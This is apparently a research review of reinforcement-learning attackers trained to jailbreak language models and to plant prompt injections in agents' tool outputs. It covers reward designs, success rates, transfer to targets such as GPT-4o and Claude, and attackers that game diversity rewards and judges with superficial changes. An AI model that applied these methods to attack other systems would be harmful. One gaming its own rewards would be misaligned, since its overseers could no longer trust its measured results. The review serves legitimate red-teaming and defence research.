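Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe R2J in *Rewrite to Jailbreak*. Their attacker is Llama-3-8B. For each request, the program keeps a list of attempts, which begins with rewrites by GPT-3.5. It then repeats four steps:

1. It sorts the attempts by score and takes the best five for each request.
2. It fine-tunes the attacker to turn the original request into these five rewrites.
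3. The attacker rewrites the best three attempts once more.
4. The target answers the new rewrites, and the program scores them and adds them to the list.

After 20 rounds, the list holds about 60 attempts per request. Each round starts fine-tuning from the original Llama-3-8B, so only the list carries progress from one round to the next. Huang and colleagues expect that training on five different rewrites of each request will keep the attacker's output varied, but they don't report a diversity score.

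GPT-3.5 rates the harmfulness of the reply and the similarity between the rewrite and the original request, each from one to five, and the score is the sum of the two ratings. On a sample of 50, GPT-3.5's scores agreed fairly well with those of five human experts.

On the 520 AdvBench requests, R2J succeeded 87% of the time against GPT-3.5 and 75% against Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with 63% and 25% for PAIR. These rates count any reply that contains none of 49 listed phrases, provided the rewrite scored at least three for similarity. The list includes the word "illegal", so a reply that complies but adds a warning counts as a refusal, while an evasive reply can count as a success. Huang and colleagues report an improvement of over 20% on other methods for both targets, but an attack called ArtPrompt had a slightly higher success rate on GPT-3.5. (R2J's replies scored higher for harmfulness,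 at 4.20 compared with 3.69.)

R2J also trained on these same 520 requests. When the trained attacker started again with at most 30 queries per request, it succeeded 78% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 68% on Llama-2.

Huang and colleagues then ran the attacker on new targets without changing its weights. The version trained against GPT-3.5 succeeded on 85% of requests against both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and on 61% against Llama-2-7b-chat. To test transfer to new goals, they ran attackers trained on three other lists of requests on AdvBench. These scored between 56% and 74% with GPT-3.5 as the target, and between 43% and 64% with Llama-2.

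It is unclear how much of this success comes from training. In the transfer tests, the attacker keeps rewriting its best attempt so far and gets a score each time, which is a search much like PAIR's. Testing an untrained Llama-3-8B with the same 30 queries would show what the fine-tuning added, but the paper does not include this comparison.

The rewrites did help with defence. The team taught a model with little safety training to refuse either the original AdvBench requests or R2J's rewrites of them. On three other lists of requests, the model's average failure rate fell from 60% to 18% after training on the originals and to 12% after training on the rewrites.

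### Learning from failed attacks

R2J's attacker only imitates the attempts at the top of its list, so it never learns what to avoid. Diao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SEAS*, use pairs instead. Their attacker writes five attacks for each prompt, and the program matches attacks that worked with attacks that failed. It then trains the attacker by direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

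−log σ(β × [log(π(s)/π₀(s)) − log(π(f)/π₀(f))])

Here s is the successful attack, f is the failed one, π₀ is the attacker from the previous round, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the attacker becomes more likely than π₀ to write s rather than f.

Each round used about 4,800 pairs and also trained the target. After three rounds, the attacks' success rate on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which was not the training target, had risen from 6% to 57%. The attacks seem to have become somewhat less varied, though Diao and colleagues describe them as highly diverse. The average similarity between attacks was 0.42 for the initial attacker and 0.47 for the pooled attacks of all four versions of the attacker, although pooling should normally add variety.

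The SEAS attacker reads three example prompts and writes a new one, so it has no original request to preserve. A rewriter trained on pairs would need a definition of success that includes preserving the request's intent.

### When the rewrite asks for something milder

A reward for rewriting has to measure how well the original intent is preserved as well as harm. Suppose an attacker rewrites REQUEST in three ways, and two judges score the harm in the reply and how much of the original intent remains. The scores here are invented.

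| Rewrite | Harm | Intent | Harm alone | Harm + intent | Harm × intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: faithful, refused | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| B: faithful, partly answered | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.54 |
| C: milder, fully answered | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.16 |

If the reward is harm alone, C's advantage under GRPO is +0.98 and B's is +0.39, so training pushes the attacker most strongly towards the milder question. If the reward is the product of the scores, B's advantage is +1.35 and C's is −0.32, so C becomes rarer. Adding the scores also ranks B first, but then a faithful rewrite that fails earns the same reward as one that succeeds at the wrong task.

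R2J adds the scores for harmfulness and similarity. A faithful rewrite that the target refuses scores 1 for harmfulness and 5 for similarity, which gives it the same total as a drifted rewrite that scores 4 and 2. When a request has few better attempts, both can be among the five that the attacker imitates. The later cut-off at three points removes drifted rewrites from the results but not from the training data.

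In several of the published examples, the rewrite asks for noticeably less than the original request did. One of the replies presented as harmful is an invented news story about giant sequoias that hum.

Later attackers check for the original intent at different stages. *CHASE* (2026) has an independent judge score how faithful the rewrite is. *SEMA* (2026) scores the target's final answer on its match with the original intent, its risk and its level of detail. Checking the rewrite takes less compute because the program can do it before querying the target. Checking the answer also catches cases where the rewrite is faithful but the target answers an easier question.

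### The three stages of Jailbreak-R1

*Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains its attacker, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first by imitation and then in two stages of reinforcement learning. The attacker writes a plan before each attack.

For the imitation stage, the team took jailbreaks from WildTeaming, a collection based on real users' attempts. They removed any that were long or had lost their original intent, then used clustering to pick 2,000 varied examples. Qwen wrote a plan and a new attack modelled on each example, and the team fine-tuned Qwen on these plans and attacks. Asking the model to plan its attacks helped considerably during this training, but not before it.

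The exploration stage uses 1,000 requests and no target. A small classifier, trained on 7,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4, decides whether each attack still seeks what the request asked for. If it does not, the attack earns nothing. If it does, the reward is

1 + diversity rank

The program ranks the consistent attacks on the same request by how little each resembles the others in wording and embedding. The most typical attack scores 0 and the most unusual scores 1. The attacker therefore practises staying on the subject and varying its approach before it has to succeed.

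A rank gives only the order, so six nearly identical attacks still receive ranks from 0 to 1, and the reward does not fall if the whole group becomes less varied. The comparison also covers only one request at a time, so an attacker could reuse the same six tactics for every request without losing any reward.

In the last stage, the attacker trains on 5,000 more requests. A successful attack earns 1 plus its diversity rank, and a failed attack earns 0. The attacker therefore can't collect novelty rewards for attacks that don't work, which was a problem with the curious attacker. The intent classifier now controls only the diversity bonus, so an attack that has drifted from the original request can still earn 1 if the judge accepts the reply. The judge receives the original request, which gives some protection against this.

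The team tested the attacker on HarmBench, using that benchmark's classifier as the judge. They also trained a version called Zero, which skips imitation.

| Target | PAIR | Zero | Jailbreak-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 48.5% | 71.0% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o | 35.0% | 53.5% | 62.0% |
| Claude 3.5 | 18.5% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.5% | 30.5% | 47.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 31.5% | 53.0% | 65.5% |
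| Llama-3-8B | 32.5% | 42.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.5% | 76.0% | 87.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 79.0% | 91.5% | 89.5% |

Imitation made the attacks more successful and more varied. On a diversity scale that combines wording and embeddings, the full system scored between 0.96 and 0.99, and Zero scored between 0.84 and 0.88. Guo and colleagues conclude that an attacker with no knowledge of jailbreaks settles on a few tactics. Still, Zero did better than PAIR on every target, so imitation is useful but not essential. RL-Hammer also trains without a starting dataset. Zero even needed slightly fewer tries per success, 1.72 compared with 2.05.

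Imitation accounted for the large increase in diversity. The later stages generally raised the success rate but lost some of that diversity. The exploration stage mainly reduced the number of tries needed and barely changed the success rate. Without it, the finished attacker's attacks were slightly less varied.

The attacker had probably seen some of the test requests, because the team lists 397 HarmBench requests among its training material. The team also doesn't name the target used in the main training run, so it is unclear which of the open models were new to the attacker. That target was probably an open model, since training required changing its weights. If so, the results on Claude and Gemini show the attacker transferring to new targets.

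In a separate experiment, extra training against Llama-2 raised the attacker's success on that model by 3.8% and also raised it on two other models, but lowered it by 4.3% on Llama-3-8B. The target models seem to share some weaknesses but not others.

### When the target refuses everything

An attacker learns nothing from a group of attacks that all fail. Jailbreak-R1 writes six attacks per request. If each has a 1% chance of success, only 6% of groups contain a success, a problem researchers call sparse reward. If the chance is 20%, 74% of groups contain at least one success, and almost none contain only successes.

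Imitation helps by raising the attacker's initial success rate. Guo and colleagues also make the target easier to jailbreak by fine-tuning copies of it on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, for one, two or three passes through the data. The attacker trains against the weakest copy first and finishes with the strongest. The attacker's reward rose steadily under this schedule, but not when it trained directly against the intact target. By their description, the main run never includes the intact target, so the method relies on attacks that work on a slightly weakened model also working on the original.

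Auto-RT, by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AUTO-RT*, keeps both models in the reward:

- 0 if the weakened target gives a safe reply
- 1 if only the weakened target gives a harmful reply
- 2 if both targets give harmful replies

An attacker that never jailbreaks the intact target can still learn from the difference between 0 and 1. Auto-RT calls this progressive reward tracking.

The weakened target has to resemble the original, because a badly damaged model's failures may be a poor guide to the intact model's. To choose the target, Auto-RT makes a series of increasingly weakened copies and sends the same attacks to all of them. An attack that works on one copy should normally work on every weaker copy too. Suppose an attack fails on copy 1, works on copy 2, fails on copy 3 and works on copy 4. Copy 2 is then the "first inverse", the first copy on which the attack works even though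 it fails on a weaker one. Auto-RT calculates how often each copy is the first inverse and picks the last copy before this rate rises sharply. In tests on six targets, this choice gave the best results, and weakening the target further did not help.

Partial credit can help or hurt, depending on the target. In *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to choose rewriting moves and compared two rewards. One gave partial credit based on how closely the reply resembled a reference answer, and the other was all or nothing. Partial credit did slightly better on two Llama models and on every target protected by a safety classifier. On Qwen3-4B, which was easier to attack, it scored 46%, compared with 63% for the all-or-nothing reward. A reply can resemble a harmful answer without being one, so partial credit may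 mislead an attacker that already has enough successes to learn from.

### Auto-RT's strategies and early stopping

Auto-RT uses two copies of Vicuna-7B. One writes a general strategy for rewording requests, and the other applies it to each request. Auto-RT trains only the strategy writer, using PPO, an actor-critic method like DeepMind's. Successes are even rarer in this set-up, because a useful strategy has to work on many requests.

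Before querying the target, the program checks whether the strategy differs enough from earlier ones and whether the rewrite keeps the request's intent. If either check fails, the program penalizes the attacker and doesn't query the target. If both pass, the reward depends only on the targets' replies, so extra novelty can't make up for a failed attack. A milder request can't earn a reward unless it passes the intent check. The ICLR version, *Auto-RT* (2026), describes a similar step as "Dynamic Strategy Pruning".

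Liu and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each of 16 open models. They used half of a set of HarmBench requests for training and the other half for testing, with Llama Guard 2 as the judge in both. They then hardened each model against the strategies found and attacked it again. The table shows averages over the 16 models.

| Method | ASR | Similarity between strategies (lower is more varied) | ASR on the hardened target |
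|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 21.3% | 0.73 | 7.8% |
| Imitation | 23.3% | 0.87 | 6.2% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 21.8% | 0.57 | 16.0% |
| With early stopping only | 24.7% | 0.52 | 38.3% |
| With progressive rewards only | 29.2% | 0.61 | 38.3% |
| Auto-RT, with both | 38.4% | 0.52 | 38.2% |

Early stopping and progressive rewards worked better together than their separate gains would suggest. Progressive rewards raised success more than early stopping did, but on their own they made the strategies more alike on 11 of the 16 targets. Easier rewards probably let the attacker settle sooner on a strategy that works, while the novelty check in early stopping pushes it to keep trying new ones. Imitation produced by far the most repetitive strategies, and they were the least useful once the target had learned to resist them.

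Auto-RT had the highest success rate on 13 of the 16 targets. Its largest gain over plain reinforcement learning was on Gemma-2-2B, where the success rate rose from 6% to 48%. On Llama-3-8B, it rose only from 14.6% to 15%. On R2D2, a model trained specifically to resist attacks, few-shot prompting scored 27% and Auto-RT 12%.

Auto-RT's figures for hardened targets are difficult to explain. With early stopping alone, the average success rate was 24.7% on the original targets and 38.3% after hardening. On Gemma-2-2B it rose from 7% to 48%. Hardening should not make a model easier to attack, so the defence may have damaged the targets, or the attacker may have had some advantage in the second run. These figures are therefore weak evidence that Auto-RT keeps finding new strategies, though it may well do so.

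The success rates are also higher than a typical strategy would achieve, because each one is the average for the 100 strategies that did best on the test requests, out of as many as 9,000. Selecting strategies this way favors those that were lucky on the test requests. If 9,000 strategies each had the same 12.6% chance of success on each of 100 requests, the best 100 would still average over 20%. The average success rate of the unmodified requests was 12.6%, so this selection may account for much of the weaker methods' scores.

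Auto-RT also attacked two larger models, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, as if their weights were unavailable. It weakened each model by putting examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. Its attacks succeeded about 15% of the time on Llama and 14% on Qwen, compared with 5% on both for plain reinforcement learning. Auto-RT did not test whether a strategy writer trained against one target works on another.

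### Three scores on the same target

All three teams attacked the 7B chat version of Llama-2, but their success rates measure different things.

| System | ASR on Llama-2-7B | Judge | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2J | 75% | Refusal phrases, plus a similarity threshold | Training requests, after about 60 attempts each |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 65.5% | HarmBench classifier | HarmBench requests, apparently with up to 5 attempts each |
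| Auto-RT | 13.5% | Llama Guard 2 | Average success of the best 100 strategies on unseen requests |

Auto-RT's much lower success rate isn't directly comparable with the others, because it is an average over strategies, while the other rates allow several tries per request. If each of Auto-RT's best strategies had an independent 13.5% chance of working on a request, at least one of five would work 52% of the time, and at least one of 30 would work 99% of the time. The true figures would be lower, because real strategies tend to fail on the same hard requests.

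Baseline scores also vary between papers. PAIR scored 63% on GPT-3.5 when Huang and colleagues tested it and 48.5% when Guo and colleagues did, using different requests and a different judge. That difference is larger than the one between R2J and Jailbreak-R1 on the same model. Guo and colleagues also list an average of 22% for AutoDAN, an attack that evolves handwritten jailbreaks. They tested it on only four of their eight targets, where its scores average 55%. The average would be 27% even if the other four counted as zero.

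## RL-Hammer and the exploitation of diversity rewards

Jailbreak-R1 learned its first tactics by imitating existing jailbreaks. RL-Hammer, which Wen and colleagues at Meta and the University of Maryland published in October 2025, starts with no example attacks and still succeeds against well-defended targets. But its attacks are very similar to each other. When the team rewarded the attacker for variety, it learned to raise its diversity scores with superficial changes.

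RL-Hammer uses GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as an attacker, mainly for prompt injection. The attacker receives a goal, such as getting a home assistant to unlock the front door, and writes an instruction to plant in the output of a tool the target is using. A program then checks whether the target called the right tool with the right details.

### Training without example attacks

Plain GRPO reached an attack success rate (ASR) of about 60% against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its ASR stayed near zero against Meta-SecAlign-8B, which Meta had trained to ignore planted instructions, because the attacker succeeded too rarely to learn. Training on the easy target first and then switching to a harder one didn't help, because the attacker had become too specialised.

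Wen and colleagues noticed that, midway through training on the easy target, a few attacks also worked on the robust one. They therefore trained against both from the start, with this reward:

- 1 if the attack works on both targets
- α if it works only on the robust target
- 1 − α if it works only on the easy target
- 0 if it works on neither

Suppose four of eight attacks work only on the easy target, one works on both and three fail. With α = 0.5, GRPO gives the attack that works on both an advantage of +1.89, the partial successes +0.38 and the failures −1.13. If only success on both targets earned a reward, the partial successes would get −0.38, the same as the failures. In the team's tests, training with the all-or-nothing reward was much slower and produced weaker attacks.

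The easy target provides rewards almost immediately, since the untrained attacker already succeeded on 25% of goals against it. Auto-RT gets a similar benefit from a weakened copy of its target, but making that copy usually requires the target's weights. RL-Hammer uses a different, easier model instead, so it can train an attacker against commercial models through their public interfaces.

The team also removed the KL penalty. Even at β = 0.01, the penalty noticeably lowered the attacker's reward, and removing it meant the program no longer had to run the starting model for comparison. The attacks stayed readable, which Wen and colleagues attribute to starting from a model that already wrote natural text.

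Finally, the attacker has to enclose each attack in fixed markers, and it earns a reward only if the attack both works and follows this format. Without this rule, attacks became extremely long and repetitive, and sometimes turned into gibberish. Giving a separate reward for the format didn't work, because the attacker learned to follow the format but neglected making the attacks work.

Training RL-Hammer takes many queries. It makes 40 passes over 310 goals and generates eight attacks per goal in each pass, for a total of 99,200 attacks, each sent to at least two targets. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports that AutoInject, a later trained attacker, performs competitively with RL-Hammer using fewer queries.

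### Success and transfer

The main test used 100 new goals from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which the target has only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants it to use. RL-Hammer's ASR was 98% on GPT-4o and 72% on GPT-5. The paper's results for GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet are below the 80% minimum it claims for every target.

The table shows how each trained attacker performed on other targets without changes to its weights. All the attackers also trained against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

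| Trained against | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 1% | 56% | 0% | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 | 63% | 72% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 92% | 10% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 0% | 8% | 83% | 36% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26% | 0% | 24% | 8% | 77% |

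No attacker scored above 1% on GPT-5 without training against it. Even one that scored 92% on GPT-5-mini failed on GPT-5 every time. Transfer within a model family can also be nearly perfect, as when the attacker trained against Meta-SecAlign-8B scored 99% on the 70-billion-parameter version. A low transfer score is therefore weak evidence of how well a target would resist an attacker trained against it.

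On AgentDojo, a more realistic benchmark with many tools, RL-Hammer succeeded in 51% of attacks on GPT-4o and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models carried out only 63% and 40% of the same actions when the user openly asked for them, so the attack rates are closer to the maximum than they look.

The team tested jailbreaks on AdvBench requests, with the HarmBench classifier as the judge. RL-Hammer succeeded on 99% of requests against GPT-4o and 97% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jailbreak-R1, with ten tries per request, succeeded on 47% and 3%. The comparison probably favours RL-Hammer because it trains against its targets, whereas Jailbreak-R1's attacks had to transfer to them.

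### Rewards for variety

RL-Hammer's attacker often ends up using one pattern that works for almost any goal, adding the same kind of text before and after the goal. Wen and colleagues note that a tester could then discard the attacker and reuse the text. Training may not be the only cause of this pattern, because the attacker's instructions had suggested adding text in those places.

The team tried four diversity rewards and one combination. The first used BLEU, which measures shared word sequences, and the second used BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their meaning in context. The third used embedding distance, and the fourth used GPT-4o-mini to classify whether two attacks relied on the same strategy. In the table, lower similarity means more diversity, and the strategy column gives the share of pairs that GPT-4o-mini classified as using the same strategy.

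| Reward for variety | BLEU | BERTScore | Embedding similarity | Same strategy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 96% | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 63% | 100% |
| BERTScore | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 2% | 98% |
| Embedding | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 1% | 99% |
| Strategy judge | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0% | 98% |
| BLEU and embedding | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1% | 97% |
| Unmodified goals | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0% | 31% |

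Every reward greatly improved the score it was based on, with almost no loss of success. But when Wen and colleagues read the attacks, they found that the attacker was still mostly using one strategy.

With the BLEU reward, the attacker varied capital letters and swapped words. Shared wording almost disappeared, but embedding similarity rose from 0.65 to 0.72, so by that measure the attacks became more alike in meaning.

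With the embedding reward, the attacker put an irrelevant random question in front of the same attack. Only the attack has to work, so the attacker can change the question freely, which makes the embeddings less similar. Suppose an embedding gives equal weight to the attack and the question, and that the questions are unrelated to one another and to the attack. Two texts with the same attack but different questions would then have a similarity of only 0.5. If the question had twice the weight, the similarity would be 0.2.

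The random questions apparently distorted the strategy judge's results too. It labeled only 1% of these pairs as using the same strategy, although the team found a shared strategy when they read the attacks. It also gave a perfect score to the unmodified goals, which use no strategy. When the judge supplied the reward, the share of pairs it labeled the same fell to 0%, while embedding similarity stayed where it had been without any reward. This is consistent with gaming of the reward, but the paper gives no examples of these attacks.

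Wen and colleagues give no examples for BERTScore or the combined reward either. Combining BLEU with embeddings prevented the attacker from improving one score at the expense of the other, and it produced the lowest embedding similarity of all. But they don't single it out as a solution, and they conclude overall that genuine variety remains an open problem.

The clearest real variety came from separate training runs. With different random seeds, one attacker adopted a polite, deferential tone and another a commanding one. A developer could train several attackers for more variety, but each additional one would need roughly 99,200 more attacks.

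### Rewarding strategies instead

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways of making their attacker's choice of words more random. One slightly increased variety but was hard to tune. The other kept the randomness steady but did not change the attacker's dominant strategy. They suggest rewarding new strategies directly.

*CoFiBreak* found that attack embeddings depend more on the request than on the strategy. In one comparison, two attacks with the same request and strategy had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing the strategy lowered this to 0.65, while changing the request lowered it to 0.35. The method therefore uses a language model to label each attack's strategy and rewards strategies that are rare in the group. It also rewards distance between embeddings, after removing the effect of the request.

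Only attacks that pass a threshold for success can earn these diversity rewards. Without the threshold, diversity rose from 0.26 to 0.32, but ASR@1 fell from 67% to 41%. Using a separate list of 397 tactics, the team found 1.6 to 2 times as many tactics in its successful attacks as in the same number of successful SEMA attacks. The extra labelling and embedding cost about $24 per training run. However, the attacker can't get credit for a strategy that isn't on the training list.

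Narrow attacks can also limit what a defender learns. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used RL-Hammer to generate training data for Qwen3-4B and found that the attacks clustered around two templates. After Qwen3-4B was trained on these attacks, its failure rate on one unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, although its average failure rate over unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%.

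They then rewarded attacks whose strategies could not be explained using a growing dictionary of earlier strategies. Over five phases of training, the failure rate of defenders trained on the new attacks fell from 50% to 20% with this reward, but rose from 20% to 25% without it. The trend is encouraging, but the final failure rates differ by only five percentage points.

### Exploiting the judge's mistakes

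An attacker can exploit a judge much as it can exploit a diversity measure, raising the measured ASR without increasing harmful compliance. This happened when Lee and colleagues trained a GFlowNet attacker with a hate-speech classifier as the judge. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also describes reinforcement-learning attackers that raised their scores without achieving their goals.

RL-Hammer's injection results largely avoid this problem because a program checks the tool calls. Its jailbreak results depend on the HarmBench classifier, and Wen and colleagues don't report having people or a second judge check them.

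*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the most extensive evidence of inflated success rates. People labelled 6,642 replies that an automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. They found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, although the paper's percentages reverse this split. If the counts are right, 78% of the flagged replies were false successes. The labellers were not especially strict, since they counted partial compliance, and even instructions that wouldn't work, as harmful.

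Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample of these replies. The sample left out every reply StrongREJECT had marked as safe, including most plain refusals, so the judges may do better on ordinary replies.

The errors also changed the ranking of attacks. Best-of-N, which sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and keeps the reply that looks most harmful, had the highest reported ASR in one comparison. It had the lowest after the team multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flagged replies that were truly harmful. Like a trained attacker, Best-of-N selects for whatever the judge accepts, even though it has no weights to train.

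*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from an attacker trained with a GRPO-style method to test the safeguards on a bank's AI systems. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the attacks. The team picked out 274 attacks that the judge had counted as successes, even though its explanations suggested that they had achieved something other than their goal. One author reviewed them and found that all 274 successes were false. Because the team chose suspicious cases, this doesn't give an overall error rate. They caution that a judge's mistake doesn't prove that the attacker learned to exploit it.

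### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to evaluate attacks with a different judge from the one used in training. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) did this for attacks optimised against StrongREJECT. Under the HarmBench classifier, the optimised attack still beat a simpler rival on seven of eight targets and tied on the eighth, so most of its advantage was not specific to StrongREJECT.

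However, the choice of second judge can greatly change the ASR. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) rescored the same 12 million replies and found that one judge labeled 4.4% of them unsafe and another only 0.3%. Judges can also make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, three of the judges each correctly labeled only 17% to 30% of the replies that all the other judges got wrong.

A second judge may also reject real successes. A model that Liu and colleagues tested rejected 223 of the 274 false successes, but it accepted only 66.5% of the successes that Opus had credited in the wider data. Some of those may also have been false, so it is unclear how many real successes the model rejected.

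People can audit a sample of the replies. For *RedDarwin* (2026), two annotators each checked 100 replies and agreed with the judge on 95% and 96% of them. An audit of this size is affordable but imprecise, since five disagreements in 100 are compatible with a true disagreement rate of roughly 2% to 11%. Easy replies can also hide the judge's poor performance on difficult ones. Larger audits are expensive. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled 2,370 replies in-house and used a labelling service for another 4,272, but could not afford to look for harmful replies that the first judge had missed.

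Graded scoring gives weak or vague replies less credit than complete ones. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 5 for this reason, which also gives the search more feedback. But an attacker may earn partial credit without ever fully succeeding, and someone still has to decide which score counts as a success. Grading also can't correct a judge that misjudges the reply. On Llama-3.1-8B's replies, *A Coin Flip for Safety* found no consistent relationship between individual judges' scores and human ratings.

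The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies per request before counting a success, which requires more queries. It also selects the 41 of 100 requests that judges handled best, raising average accuracy to 70%. This selection makes comparisons more reliable but leaves out harms that are difficult to judge, which may be the ones that most need testing.

Simple rules can block known tricks with little effort. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker sometimes answered the harmful request instead of writing an attack, so they gave a prompt score of zero to any text formatted like an answer. Developers can also look for a judge's weaknesses before training begins. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tests which known flaws a model exploits when trained against a given judge. The experiments took about 242 GPU hours.

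## Jailbreak-Zero and a general-purpose attacker, tested on new goals

Researchers usually test a trained attacker on new requests of the kinds it trained on. Developers also have to test for kinds of harm that nobody trained the attacker to elicit, and they may not have a judge for these yet. Two projects from 2026 measured how well an attacker trained on some kinds of harm does on others.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* describes an attacker that a team at NVIDIA built from Qwen3-8B, a small, safety-trained model. As with OpenAI's 2024 attacker, much of the training material is generated, including the questions used to determine the reward.

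### From a one-line description to a reward

The goals come from garak, an open-source tool that checks language models for weaknesses. The team trained the attacker on 15 goals, most of them about getting insults, slurs, threats or sexual content from the target. They kept six others for testing, all related to code, such as writing malware or importing software packages that don't exist.

A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, reads a short description of each goal and writes three things:

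- specific examples of the goal
- general ways to disguise such a request
- five yes-or-no questions about the target's reply, to which "yes" means that the attack worked

The program pairs an example with a disguise to make each instruction, and the team trained the attacker on 36,220 of them. The attacker writes five attacks for each instruction, the target answers them, and a judge model grades the answers using the five questions. A successful attack scores 1, a failed attack scores 0, and output with no readable attack scores −0.2. GRPO uses these scores to update the attacker. The best version went through the instructions three times and wrote about 543,000 attacks, more than five times as many as RL-Hammer needed.

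In earlier experiments with a single goal, the team took the reward directly from garak's detectors, programs that mostly search a reply for fixed patterns. The malware detector checks only whether the reply contains code, so the attacker learned to earn the reward with a vague request for a script. With 15 goals and separate questions for each, the team found no significant exploitation of this kind.

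### Results on the six new goals

The attacker succeeded 85% of the time on the goals used in training, compared with 34% for the untrained Qwen3-8B. On the six new goals, it succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the untrained model. The untrained model was a fairly strong baseline because it received the same detailed instructions, including the suggested disguises.

The team had selected this attacker for its success on familiar goals, but another version, trained against Qwen3-8B instead of Gemma-3-12b, reached 38% on the new goals. Success on familiar goals was therefore a poor guide to which attacker would do best on new ones. It was also a poor guide to when to stop training, because it was highest after three passes through the data, while success on some of the new goals peaked earlier.

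Training multiplied the success rate by 2.5 on familiar goals and by 1.4 to 1.8 on new ones. These gains aren't directly comparable, because the judge changed along with the goals. Success on familiar goals was measured with the generated questions, and success on new goals with garak's detectors, which weren't used to train this attacker. The test on new goals is demanding, because an attacker that had only learned to satisfy the questions would score no higher on the detectors after training.

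However, the detectors missed malware in programming languages they didn't recognise, and they counted as successes some replies in which the target refused the exact request but supplied related code. On some new goals both models scored zero because the generated instructions had lost a detail that the detector checked for. Three of the six goals concern invented software packages. These are errors rather than something a model would refuse to write, so an attack can succeed on them without overcoming refusal training. Each version of the attacker comes from a single training run, so it is uncertain how large the gains would be in a repeat experiment.

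### Variety within each goal

The untrained model's successful attacks were on average slightly more diverse than those of the best of the trained attackers, measured by the embedding distance between attacks on the same goal. This loss of diversity is small compared with the collapse that plain reinforcement learning often causes. The instructions probably explain much of the remaining variety, because each one includes an example and a disguise, and the attacker tended to use both. Among the trained attackers, those that were more successful also produced more varied attacks.

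The team's diversity reward penalizes attacks that resemble a fixed collection written by the untrained Qwen3-8B. The reward helped in one set-up, where the attacker's successful attacks became more varied than the untrained model's, but made training collapse in another. The set-ups differed in the target, the judge and the length of training, so it isn't clear which of these mattered.

This reward also doesn't compare the attacker's new attacks with one another, so an attacker that found one text unlike anything in the collection could keep repeating it without a penalty. RL-Hammer exploited gaps in other diversity rewards.

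### Why Jailbreak-Zero starts from a policy

The NVIDIA attacker receives a specific example of what to ask for. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives its attacker only a policy, a written description of a whole class of prohibited content. The team, at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, used the 14 policies of Meta's Llama Guard classifier, which cover subjects such as violent crimes, privacy and elections. The attacker decides what to ask for, and any reply that violates the policy counts as a success.

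Hu and colleagues argue against using a fixed list of requests. No list can include every risk, and someone has to extend it whenever the rules change. A developer may also train a model on the listed requests, which can raise its score without making it much safer. Other work supports these concerns. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that AdvBench and HarmBench rely too heavily on openly alarming words, and that models that score well on them can do badly when the same intent is worded differently. The classifiers that screen prompts may have a similar problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a 57.2% drop in performance on prompts that did not come from public benchmarks, and suggests that benchmark prompts may have leaked into the classifiers' training data.

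Unlike a list, a policy lets the attacker look for the mildest request that still counts as a violation, with no original request to check its intent against. Active Attacks also used a Llama Guard model as the judge, and some of its saved attacks were ordinary medical and legal questions. A high success rate under a policy could therefore mean many serious failures or many borderline ones.

### Coverage, diversity and fidelity

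Because the attacker can choose easy subjects, Hu and colleagues report three measures besides ASR.

Coverage is the share of policies for which more than 10% of the attacker's attempts succeed, a somewhat arbitrary threshold. An attack counts only if its wording differs enough from earlier successes. Of all the distinct two-word sequences found in the new attack or an earlier success, fewer than one third can appear in both.

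To measure diversity, the program takes up to 1,000 successful attacks on each policy and groups them by embedding. It counts each group, and each attack that fits in no group, as one topic, then averages the number of topics over the policies. This measures variety of subject at least as much as variety of tactic. Having few successes on a policy can also lower an attacker's score, because there are fewer attacks to count topics from.

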